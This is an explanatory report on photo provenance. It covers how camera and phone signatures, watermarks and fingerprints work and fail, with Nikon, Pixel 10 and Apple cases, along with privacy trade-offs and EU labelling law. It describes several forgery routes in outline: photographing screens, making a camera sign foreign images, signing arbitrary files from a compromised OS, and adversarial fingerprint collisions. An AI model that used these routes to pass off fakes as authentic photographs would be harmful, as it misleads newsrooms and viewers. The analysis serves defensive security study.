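A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. In most cameras each cell measures only red, green or blue light, so software has to fill in the missing colours, a step called demosaicing. The software then corrects for the lens, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result. Finally, the camera signs the picture and adds its certificate. An attacker can exploit each of these steps in a different way.

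| Link | What has to hold | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The lens faces the event itself | A genuine record for a photograph of a screen or a print |
| Sensor | The pixel data really come from the sensor | Invented data that every later step treats as a photograph |
| Image processing | The software changes how the scene looks, not what is in it | New or altered content that enters the picture before the signing |
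| Operating system | Only the genuine camera app can request a signature | The device's signature on any file |
| Signing key | The private key never leaves the device | Signatures made on any computer, in the device's name, until somebody revokes the certificate |
| Certificate | The authority issues certificates only to genuine devices | A camera's identity for software that has no camera |

A manufacturer has to decide where in this chain to sign. If the sensor signs its raw output, the signature protects the pixels from the start, but it no longer matches once software has turned them into a viewable picture. If the software signs the finished picture, viewers can check it directly, but the signature also covers anything an attacker inserted earlier in the chain. Apple (2026), in a September account of its own system, rejects both options as inadequate.

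### Photographing a screen

The simplest attack doesn't tamper with the camera or the signed file. Somebody displays a generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its images. The camera did take the photograph, and the record gives the right time. The photograph passes validation because every assertion in the record is true. The viewer's mistake is to assume that the camera was pointed at a real event rather than a picture of one.

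A camera can look for signs that it is photographing a screen. A depth sensor, a second lens or the slight shake of the photographer's hand can reveal that everything in the frame lies on one flat surface. But posters, paintings and leaked documents are flat too, and people have honest reasons to photograph them. If a camera did not sign photographs of flat scenes, some of the whistleblowers who most need a signature would not get one. The camera could instead record the depth measurements and let viewers judge, but few of them would know how to read the data.

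Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that specialist apps for capturing evidence have checked for photos taken of a screen for some time. Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that began building such an app, now called ProofMode, with the Guardian Project about fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. Screen checks give a probability, whereas a signature either passes or fails, so a viewer who sees only "verified" cannot tell how close the decision was.

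### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon presented the function as protection for people and companies harmed by falsified or manipulated pictures. To use it, owners applied through an online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loaded a certificate onto the camera.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned the camera, soon found that its function for merging several exposures into one picture could put a valid signature on an image the camera had not captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported on 5 September that Nikon had suspended the service, nine days after the release. Nikon did not describe the problem, but PetaPixel thought Horshack's discovery was almost certainly the reason.

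Horshack first got his Z6 III to sign a picture taken with another camera. Within weeks, he also got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photo of it on a screen, so it would not show the loss of quality that can reveal a rephotographed screen.

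The key and the certificate had worked as intended. The image processing let in outside content, and the camera then signed the result as its own. A manufacturer whose cameras sign pictures at the end of processing has to make sure that no camera function can let in outside content, including functions that engineers designed long before anyone considered signing pictures.

After Nikon suspended the service, owners could not install new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing photographs until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate. An attacker could keep signing by not connecting. Nikon therefore told users later that month that it would invalidate every certificate issued between launch and suspension. This also affected people who had used the camera honestly, and Nikon told them that they could no longer use their credentials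 as proof of provenance.

Horshack's pictures correctly failed validation when he forced a validator to check for revoked certificates, but the available tools did not check by default. The UMBC researchers found the same weakness with this camera. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change this default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could". PetaPixel's account implies that the revocation had taken effect by 22 September, but the UMBC study dates it to November, so Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages.

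### What the Pixel 10 checks before it signs

Google designed the Pixel 10, which it released in 2025, to close several openings that a conventional camera leaves. Its method relies on attestation, a hardware-backed statement about which device or software is running and in what state. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain the design, which works roughly as follows:

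1. As the phone starts, its hardware establishes a chain of trust that runs from the processor up to the operating system.
2. The camera app has a separate security chip, the Titan M2, generate a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip.
3. The phone sends Google's certificate authority an attestation. It shows that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, how recently it received security updates and which app requested the key.
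4. If everything is in order, the authority issues a certificate for the public key.
5. The phone uses the key to sign a single photograph and never uses it again.

The chip is certified as strongly resistant to attempts to extract its keys. The camera app reached Assurance Level 2, C2PA's highest, and Google wrote in September 2025 that only Android allowed a mobile app to reach that level.

The phone can also issue its own trusted timestamps without a connection. It keeps a second clock in a protected part of the processor, separate from the one the user can set, and synchronises it while online. The clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. A hiker who photographs a remote waterfall can therefore get a timestamp immediately, without having to find a signal before the certificate expires.

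Google Photos shows the viewer very little of this. For an ordinary Pixel 10 picture, the information panel shows "Media captured with a camera", and a line such as "Info by Google LLC" identifies the company that signed the record, as Google explains on its help page. Nothing in the panel indicates that the statement depends on the state of the phone's software.

Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security updates.

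### A genuine key on a compromised phone

In August 2026, the researcher behind the backdated lottery ticket showed that a photograph's provenance record can be false if the operating system is no longer trustworthy. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with a record that presents it as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app. YouTube also labelled a video he uploaded as captured with a camera, although it was not.

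Buchanan did not extract a key, which the security chip protects from theft. But the chip signs the data that the phone's software sends it and cannot verify that the data came from the sensor. Someone with full control of the operating system can pose as the camera app and use genuine keys to sign arbitrary files.

Attestation is meant to prevent compromised phones from getting certificates, and it detects the usual kind of modified phone, one that its owner has unlocked to install altered system software. But an attacker who exploits a flaw while the phone is running changes nothing that attestation reports. The phone started from approved software, the lock is still in place, and the date of the last update is correct. Google's authority therefore receives an accurate report and issues a certificate to a phone the attacker controls.

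In theory, Google's answer is to fix each flaw and then refuse certificates to phones that haven't installed the update. This works if phones get the update before attackers exploit the flaw. When Buchanan wrote, people could already use a publicly known flaw against fully updated Pixel phones. He argues that two problems would remain even with prompt updates. Governments and phone-forensics companies collect undisclosed flaws, and attackers with physical access can exploit hardware weaknesses, most of which no update can repair. He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically fix.

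Buchanan says he told the relevant parties about the finding at least 90 days before publishing it. On the day of publication, Google apparently removed the camera label from his video, and he put up another one. Buchanan pointed out that removing one label does not fix the weakness. Google does not seem to have published a statement on the finding.

His conclusion about what the signature can guarantee is convincing. He says he tested the software flaw on earlier Pixels, but his argument concerns Android attestation in general. Makers can make particular attacks harder, and one of his hardware attacks stopped working on a Samsung phone after an update, but he doubts that they can keep up with all of them.

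Very few people will take over a phone to fake a picture, so a signature still helps against casual fakes. But forgers choose subjects where a fake would benefit them. If only one in a million signed photographs is false, a viewer who picks one at random can safely ignore that possibility. A newsroom that receives 100 signed pictures of a disputed killing might still find that five are forgeries, and it may check them less carefully because signatures have always been right before. Governments, which have the best access to undisclosed flaws in phones, may also have a strong interest in such pictures.

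### Apple's digital negative

Apple (2026) introduced a different system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. It works only with the main camera, and the photographer has to switch it on. Using an analogy with film, Apple says the phone creates a secure "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a picture.

When the photographer chooses Reference mode, the camera sensor restarts in a state where its own software cannot alter the pixel data. The sensor signs the data immediately after capture, using a key that it generated in the factory and never releases. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system can still delete the picture, but cannot change a pixel or substitute another image without invalidating the signature. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, signs the few values that come from outside the sensor,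 such as the zoom and the focal length.

Apple also fixes the time of capture from both sides. The phone regularly collects a signed token from Apple's timestamp service, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest. The sensor signs that token together with the picture. Nobody could have known the token's contents before Apple issued it, so the picture cannot be older. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which shows that the picture already existed by then:

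```
time of last token ≤ time of capture ≤ time of next token
```

If a phone receives a token at 20:50, takes a picture at 21:02 and receives the next token at 21:03, the tokens place the picture within a 13-minute window. If the network fails from 20:50 until midnight, the window grows to more than three hours, but both limits still hold. An ordinary C2PA timestamp gives only the later limit, so it would not rule out a picture taken the previous year. Apple's earlier limit does rule it out, unless somebody has photographed the old picture on a screen. The window is then correct for the new photograph but does not show when the event happened.

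The negative stays on the phone until the photographer decides to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers built so that not even Apple can see the data they process. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that the servers check the signatures, confirm from factory records that the sensor and the phone belong together, and process the picture only enough to make it viewable. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that experts can examine the software to verify that it doesn't alter the negative. Apple's signing service then adds a signature to the processed picture, which is the same for every photographer.

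The photographer ends up with a normal photograph, which anyone can edit, and the reference image. If somebody erases a bystander from the photograph, viewers can switch to the reference image and see the bystander there. They compare the two pictures directly instead of relying on the chain of edits in a C2PA record, so they don't have to trust any of the editing programs. However, the reference image doesn't show who made the changes or why.

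Apple has a second defence in case someone defeats the sensor. An AI model examines the raw data for the physical characteristics that Apple's sensors should produce and keeps a running score for each sensor. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what is physically plausible, Apple can revoke all of them. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy makes it hard for an honest photographer to contest a mistake.

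### What each design asks the viewer to trust

| | Nikon Z6 III | Google Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device or service signs | The finished picture, after the camera has processed it | The finished picture, with a key in the phone's security chip | The raw data at the sensor, then the finished picture on Apple's servers |
| What the viewer has to trust | Every camera function that can produce a signed file | The phone's operating system and camera app, and Google's certificate authority | The sensor, Apple's servers and Apple's signing service |
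| What an attacker could do | Have the camera sign a picture from elsewhere | Have a compromised phone sign any file | Photograph a screen, unless Apple's secret checks detect it |

Apple's design avoids the weakness that Buchanan found in Google's, because its signature does not depend on the phone's operating system. Before Apple announced the design, Buchanan predicted that the company's control over both hardware and software would give it an advantage, and that the easiest attacks might then be optical, such as photographing a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection soon after the launch.

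The viewer has to trust Apple at almost every step, because it makes the sensor, keeps the time, runs the servers, signs the picture and decides what to revoke. One reader of Schneier's security blog complained that Apple now vouches for the image in place of the photographer or the institution. Unlike a film negative, the digital negative is also temporary by default. After developing it, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. Nobody can then develop it again to check the result, so a dispute years later would depend on Apple's signature.

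Apple's criticism of its competitors is partly unfair. Apple objects that earlier systems take the time from the device's general operating system and tie pictures to a public identity, but the Pixel 10, which came out a year earlier, has a separate protected clock and uses a new certificate for each photograph. Apple's objection that other systems sign too late is better justified.

Reference Image also reaches far fewer people than an open standard could. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that it was not available in China at launch, and that users in the EU could develop and view reference images but could not capture them with the new phones. Apple (2026) says in its product announcement that other companies' apps can display the images on Apple's latest operating systems. A newsroom that relies on C2PA tools needs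 a second procedure for pictures from these iPhones.

### How a signed photograph can expose its source

A record that helps prove where a picture came from can also help someone find the person who took it. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum study, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that C2PA products can record a picture's precise location and details about its creator. Other systems can read and exchange these data automatically. They also describe ways to connect commercial and government identity systems to the record.

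Photographers who sell their pictures may want their name attached to every copy, but someone who films soldiers may want to stay anonymous. C2PA wants credentials to be optional and allows redaction, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products implementing the standard could override these protections. In its own analysis of possible harms, to which Gregory contributed, C2PA accepts that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

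The World Privacy Forum study notes that the absence of C2PA data can itself lead a system to rate content as less trustworthy. If newsrooms came to expect this data, a source who left it out for safety would look less credible than one who could safely include it.

A signed photograph can reveal who took it even if the photographer's name and location are left out. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can see that the pictures came from the same camera. Lynch and Hanna give the example of a person who posts one picture under their real name and another anonymously. The shared key links the anonymous picture to that person's name.

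Some sources need to reveal some facts about themselves while hiding others. *Privacy for C2PA signers* describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that they work for a news agency such as AFP or Reuters without revealing their identity to a hostile government. The agency can solve this by signing the picture instead of the photographer, as long as the photographer trusts it with the original.

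Location presents a similar choice. Redacting the coordinates protects the photographer but removes evidence that the picture was taken in the right city. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a compromise using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In an early demonstration, the software proves that the recorded position lies within a given distance of a public landmark and keeps the exact coordinates secret. A viewer could learn, for example, that a picture was taken within a kilometre of a central square, but not from which window. However, if someone gave the camera false coordinates before it signed them, the proof would confirm the false location.

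### Single-use certificates and a shared signature

The Pixel 10 uses a separate certificate and key for each picture, so a shared key can't link two pictures. Google also doesn't ask photographers to log in. The attestation shows Google's certificate authority that the request comes from a genuine phone without identifying its owner, and the authority keeps no record of details such as the internet address. Lynch and Hanna write that it is "cryptographically impossible" to link two pictures.

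That fairly describes what an outsider can do by comparing keys. Google, however, issued the certificates and can recognise them, so it might be able to connect them if it kept a log of requests. Photographers who fear Google or a government that can compel it to act are relying on the company's promise not to keep such a log.

Apple keeps photographers anonymous by giving all reference images the same kind of signature, which reveals only that the picture came from one of two iPhone models. The system doesn't use location data for verification, which Gregory welcomes because such data can be inaccurate and can endanger people. However, Apple's servers receive the sensor's unique hardware identifiers when they develop a picture, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which describes a privacy notice in a test version of the software.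 Apple itself receives sensor data, a hash and the result of the assessment, but not the photograph.

Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can also verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone. This contradicts Apple's paper, which requires that no outside observer be able to determine this. This matters to a source who has sent pictures to two newspapers but is known by name to only one, because linking the pictures could reveal who sent both sets.

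The protection applies only after the photo is developed. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes Apple's support page, which warns that an undeveloped Reference photo may include the device's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. A source who sends a journalist the undeveloped photo could therefore reveal which phone took it and what was just outside the intended picture.

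### Why anonymity makes revocation harder

To withdraw a compromised camera's pictures, somebody has to know which pictures it signed. Anonymity is supposed to prevent people from knowing exactly that.

Suppose a phone has signed 500 photographs and an investigator proves that one is a forgery. If the phone used a single certificate, the issuer can revoke it and all 500 will fail, at least in validators that check for revocation. But a shared certificate also lets anyone see that the 500 belong together. If the phone used a different certificate for each photograph, with no log linking them, the issuer can revoke only the forgery's certificate. The other 499 remain valid because nobody can find them, even though the forger may have made many of them in the same way.

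Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of each photograph's identifier and the sensor that took it, but never has access to the picture, according to the passage Schneier quotes. Apple can revoke one photograph or everything from one sensor. Viewers' devices check a list of revoked pictures locally, which avoids the privacy problem that led C2PA to make its online revocation checks optional.

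The private record also puts anonymity at risk because it links every reference image to a sensor. A government that forced Apple to open it could find out which pictures came from the same phone. Apple says that revoking a sensor's pictures does not publicly reveal that they share a source. That seems to require careful timing, since an observer who saw 500 pictures become invalid at once could guess that one phone had taken them.

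Cryptography can provide stronger anonymity by letting a signer prove that they hold a certificate from a trusted authority without revealing which certificate. Not even the authority can then tell who signed. The signer can also prove that their certificate has not been revoked, but the proof stored with a photograph only covers revocations made before it was signed. If investigators discover a compromised camera a year later, they can stop it from signing new pictures but cannot identify the ones it has already signed. Designers can add a secret key that lets a chosen organisation identify the signer, but photographers then have to trust that organisation, much as they have to trust Apple.

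Apple's ability to revoke all of a phone's pictures also creates a risk for honest photographers. Another commenter on Schneier's blog asks what would stop somebody from compromising a journalist's phone to invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple's time limits could reduce the damage. If investigators can establish that an attacker first had access to the phone in June, Apple could in principle revoke only the pictures whose time window ends after that date. But Apple would have to be confident of the date, and anyone who wanted the evidence invalidated would have reason to argue for an earlier one.

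## What happens when signatures and watermarks are combined, or disagree?

When a photograph has lost its signed manifest but kept its watermark, the watermark can serve as a soft binding, with an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online database. A fingerprint can also be used to find the manifest. C2PA's specification forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one, because a link that survives changes to a picture cannot show that the picture is unchanged.

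### Finding a lost record

Suppose the newspaper from the earlier example wants its picture of the 4 May demonstration to stay traceable. Its software adds a watermark with an identifier, notes the identifier in a new manifest, signs the manifest and puts a copy in a database. The watermark has to go in before the signing because it changes the pixels and would otherwise break the hard binding. A social media platform then shrinks the picture and drops the manifest. When a reader comes across this version, the lookup that C2PA describes works roughly as follows:

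1. The validator finds no manifest in the file, so it runs the watermark detectors it supports.
2. One detector reads an identifier.
3. The validator sends the identifier and the name of the watermarking method to a lookup service, which returns a list of matching manifests. The list may be empty or have several entries.
4. The validator downloads a manifest and checks its signature and certificate as usual.
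5. If the manifest contains a fingerprint of the original picture, the validator compares it with the fingerprint of the reader's copy. A mismatch suggests that somebody has altered the picture heavily or copied the watermark from another one.
6. The validator shows the reader the recovered record.

If the picture has no watermark, the validator can search by fingerprint, or upload the whole picture and let the service search. C2PA recommends that a person compare the picture with any match found by fingerprint. Uploading shows the service's operator which picture somebody is looking at.

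Someone has to keep the database running for as long as the record should last, and C2PA leaves this to others. One example in its guidance is a consortium of news organisations whose members choose which manifests to deposit. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a lookup in Adobe's own store for pictures that carry the TrustMark watermark. Young and colleagues treat the choice between one central collection and many separate ones as an open question. Photographers also need control over the stored copies, because removing a location from the file does little good if the database still returns the full manifest. C2PA advises operators to let creators redact or withdraw what they have deposited.

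A stored copy of the original manifest can also reveal that someone has replaced it. In one of C2PA's examples, somebody takes an old video of civil unrest, gives it a new manifest and presents it as recent. A news producer looks up the video's soft binding, finds the original manifest with its earlier timestamp and decides not to trust the new one. But in another example, the attacker makes the original watermark unreadable, adds a new one and registers a false manifest under it. The lookup still works, but it returns the false manifest. C2PA relies on viewers to notice that the wrong person signed it, which they can't do unless they know who should have signed it.

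### How often the lookup succeeds

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni tested openly available methods on the same altered copies. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but the company made none of the methods tested. The table shows the share of copies for which each check succeeded.

| | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of the two |
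|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 62% | 92% |

At least one of the two image methods worked for 69% of the copies. If they had failed independently, the figure would have been about 85%, but many changes defeat both. Neither method worked on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or pictures pasted into a screenshot template. The video figure overstates the watermark's performance because it counts copies in which the detector confirmed an identifier it already expected, which is easier than finding the right record in a database. The audio watermark's 16 bits allow only 65,536 different identifiers, far too few for a large archive.

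Fingerprints differ greatly in which edits they tolerate. All the image fingerprints tested survived compression and resizing almost perfectly. But when pictures were cropped to 70% of their width and height, PDQ, a widely used fingerprint from Meta, ranked the right original first for none of them, while a fingerprint based on a neural network did so for 91%.

False matches become a bigger problem as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures match once in ten million comparisons, a search of ten million pictures returns one false match on average. To keep the chance of a false match below 1%, the rate would have to be below one in a billion, which is lower than the benchmark could measure. Most of the false matches came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on different phone cases. With near-copies counted as separate items, no fingerprint found more than 24% of the altered pictures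 at a false-match rate of about 1% per search. Watermark lookups can also go wrong. TrustMark's decoder read a seemingly valid identifier in 2.7% of altered pictures that had never had a watermark, so a validator needs to confirm that the identifier is in the database.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also attacked the fingerprints, using small pixel changes to make 87% of unrelated pictures match a chosen target under one of the best methods. The fingerprints that tolerated everyday changes best were the easiest to fool this way. The researchers conclude that neither watermarks nor fingerprints are a "security boundary" and that a match should only point to a candidate record, which somebody still has to confirm.

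Publishing a fingerprint inside a manifest also puts privacy at risk, since the researchers could reconstruct rough thumbnails from some fingerprints. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* suggests replacing the stored fingerprint with a proof that the two fingerprints are close.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out which results a company could safely show the public. They assumed that an AI service generates and signs a picture on secure servers, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, and that the watermark and fingerprint each lead to a stored manifest. A validator then makes three checks in turn.

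The manifest in the file may match the picture, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark check has five possible results. The detector may find a mark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, to one whose hash does not, or to no manifest. It may also find no mark, or the check may fail for technical reasons. The fingerprint check has the same five results. These results can combine in 75 ways, and the study lists 60 of them. Most of the other 15 are self-contradictory, such as one in which an exact copy of a picture has a different fingerprint from the original.

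The 60 combinations fall into five groups:

| Manifest in the file | Other checks | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Any listed result | 16 | High |
| Missing or does not match | Watermark leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file | 4 | High |
| Missing or does not match | Watermark leads to a manifest whose hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| Missing or does not match | No manifest through the watermark, but the fingerprint matches an entry | 18 | Lowest |
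| Missing or does not match | No usable result from either | 12 | No conclusion |

In all 20 high-confidence combinations, therefore, either the file has a valid manifest that matches it, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. Either way, the hash shows that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed. A watermark alone cannot show this, because it is meant to survive editing and still leads to the original manifest after somebody has swapped a face. It may also be a forgery copied from another picture.

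Microsoft will also vouch that the record is true, but only when its own online service both generated and signed the content.

The study argues against relying on fingerprints because they can produce false matches, the databases are expensive to maintain, and a company that switches to a better method may be unable to convert its old entries. The risk of false matches is a good reason not to trust a fingerprint by itself. But the table also gives the lowest rating to cases where the fingerprint leads to a manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file. That is hard to justify, because a matching hash is equally strong evidence however the validator found the manifest.

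### The cost of showing only certain results

Young and colleagues recommend that public validation tools consider displaying only high-confidence results. Investigators could see the rest, and any lower-confidence results shown to the public should look clearly different.

This advice would hide much of what soft bindings recover. The platform shrank the newspaper's photograph, so the recovered manifest no longer matches the file. Microsoft's scheme treats this as a low-confidence result, so the reader would not see the manifest. In C2PA's example of recovery, the platform has also changed the picture's resolution, but the reader sees the stored record and compares the two pictures by eye.

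Microsoft's advice would also leave watermarks in some AI-made pictures unreported. A screenshot has no matching hash, so a tool that followed the advice would not have reported the SynthID mark in the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell. Google's public detector, by contrast, reports a watermark even when there is no signed record.

Most ordinary files would also end in "no conclusion" until C2PA is more common, according to the study, and people might then distrust genuine recordings that lack a credential, including footage of human rights abuses. If that happens, the study suggests, tools might also display a message that they cannot establish the provenance. It would make sense to include that message from the start, because a blank result leaves viewers to guess whether the tool found nothing or is withholding something. For a resized news photograph, a tool could show the recovered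 record beside the original thumbnail, with a warning that the file has changed since it was signed.

### Real photographs that test as AI

The Microsoft study illustrates reversal attacks with scenarios in which the technology works as intended but viewers draw the wrong conclusion. In one, somebody who wants to discredit a genuine photograph makes a trivial edit with an AI tool, which correctly adds a watermark and a signed record of the edit. A validator that reads only the watermark then reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, and many viewers will dismiss the whole scene. The blurred photograph of Ro Khanna and his father shows that this can happen without an attacker.

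A fuller display reduces this risk. A validator that reads the manifest can show the original thumbnail and mark the edited area, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters. On social media, this would only work if platforms kept those details or let people download the full manifest. The defence also depends on which tool people use, because the attacker can share a screenshot from a detector that gives a less detailed result.

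In a variation, someone feeds a real picture into a generator to get a similar synthetic one. The detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the person uses that result to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues think only a signature on the original protects reliably against such claims. If photographers also stored their manifests in a shared database, they could show that the original came first.

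### AI pictures that test as real

In the opposite scenario, an attacker takes an AI-generated picture that has lost its credential and watermark, and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera capture. If the certificate's owner has reported the theft and the validator's list of trusted signers is up to date, the validator can hide the record or warn the viewer. Otherwise, even a validator that runs every check will display the false claim.

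The display can help only a little here. A validator could show how well the signing device protects its keys, so that viewers don't treat a record from a poorly secured app like one from a secure server. C2PA's assurance levels provide this information, but Young and colleagues note that there is no guidance yet on how to present it. Showing the level also would not have exposed the false Pixel photograph described earlier, because the phone had C2PA's highest rating. Prompt revocation matters more, but several validators have failed to check for revocation.

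In another of the study's scenarios, which is easier to prevent, someone changes the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a new one. A validator can avoid spreading the false date by displaying only signed information.

### Two valid checks, two different stories

Microsoft's procedure stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest that matches the file, and never reads the watermark. This allows the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues call an "Integrity Clash", which arises when an AI-generated picture with a watermark passes through an editing program that signs a record of the edit but doesn't mention AI. Both the signature and the watermark pass because they are checked separately.

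The 60 combinations don't include this case. Five of the 15 that the study leaves out have a matching manifest in the file and a watermark that leads to a different, non-matching one. A validator would find this if an AI service had stored a manifest for the picture before somebody edited it and signed it again. Microsoft describes its table as illustrative, not exhaustive, but the gap is important because the scheme rates every file with a matching manifest as high-confidence.

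To test the problem, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures and made seven versions of each, 3,500 in all. One version had no signals, one had only a watermark, one had a watermark and an honest record, and four had a watermark and a misleading record. Three of those four had also been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The researchers submitted one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site with each kind of record. With the honest record, the site identified the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the picture as edited by a person and did not mention AI. Its only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate, which was not on the trust list.

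The proposed cross-check reads both signals and sorts each picture into one of five states:

| Valid record | AI watermark | Name in the paper | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent Zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile Provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated Content | 0 |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Verified Synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, but it does not mention AI | Yes | Authenticated Fake | 2,000 |

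It sorted all 3,500 pictures correctly. Even after the everyday changes, the detector read at least 90% of the watermark's bits in every picture, well above the 75% it needed.

This shows that comparing the two signals is easy when both are intact, but the test was undemanding. It used one watermark and only AI-generated pictures. A genuine news photograph would normally have a valid record and no watermark, but no picture in the test had that combination. The 500 unmarked pictures produced no false alarms, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million signed photographs.

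The paper also maintains that C2PA's specification permits the misleading record, but that seems too simple. C2PA's guidance requires a standard manifest to record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and new content must have a source type, such as AI-generated. The researchers' record listed only an edit, so a strict validator should arguably have rejected it. Stricter validation would not remove the underlying problem, because an editing program that opens an AI picture that has lost its credential has no record of the picture's origin to pass on. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that programs check for an existing watermark before they sign.

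### What a validator should display when signals conflict

"Authenticated Fake" is a poor label to show the public, because a record that doesn't mention AI is not a claim that no AI was used. Suppose a photographer blurs a bystander's face with an AI tool that adds a watermark but no credential, then crops the picture in a program that signs it. The cross-check would label the result an authenticated fake, even though the event took place and nobody lied.

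Jia and colleagues advise against combining conflicting signals into a single score, because that would hide the disagreement. A validator could instead report that an editing program signed the file and recorded a crop, but that the picture also contains a particular AI generator's watermark, which the signed record does not explain. If the watermark leads to an earlier manifest, the validator could show both manifests with their dates and signers. A newsroom would then know what to ask the photographer. Most people scrolling through a feed would need something shorter, such as a notice that the picture's records conflict.

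### What the cross-check cannot catch

The cross-check can expose deception only when the signed record and the watermark contradict each other. If an attacker removes the watermark before signing, only the misleading record remains, and the picture looks like ordinary authenticated content. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a contradiction. The cross-check also fails if the generator never added a watermark, or if a deceptive source has made the signed record and the watermark agree.

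A validator can also miss a watermark that is still there, because it needs access to a detector for each watermark it wants to check. C2PA's list of soft-binding methods named 44 watermarks in September 2026, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Platforms could therefore cross-check every uploaded picture only if companies that keep their detectors private, or limit the number of checks, gave them access and allowed far more checks.

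## What does the law require of AI developers and platforms?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires AI companies that serve the EU to mark their output and to let people check for the mark. California, China and India have their own rules. The four jurisdictions differ most in what they require of social media platforms and in how hard a mark must be to remove.

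### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

The AI Act separates providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. It applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act also allows for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The law therefore doesn't require a mark that nobody can remove. If a company's watermark is removed, the legal question is whether it could reasonably have used a better one.

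Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to notice a deepfake label without any special tool, so the provider's hidden watermark isn't enough. Obviously artistic or satirical works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

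Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as spelling correction, or changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission also excludes source code and output that only machines will read. The boundary is unclear in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists converting a photograph to black and white both as standard editing and as a change too substantial to be exempt. It also puts blurring, the edit that left an AI watermark on Ro Khanna's family photograph, in both categories.

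A larger gap is that the duty to label doesn't apply to private individuals who make a deepfake and post it on social media without regularly earning money from it, because they are not deployers. Much of the false material that fact-checkers deal with could come from such people. The law can regulate their deepfakes only through the companies that made the generators.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

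*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December, to start marking output. Newer systems had to comply from 2 August. Deployers got no extension, although they don't have to label content from before 2 August. If the picture of the elderly French couple came from an older generator, the generator's provider had no duty under Article 50 to mark it in October.

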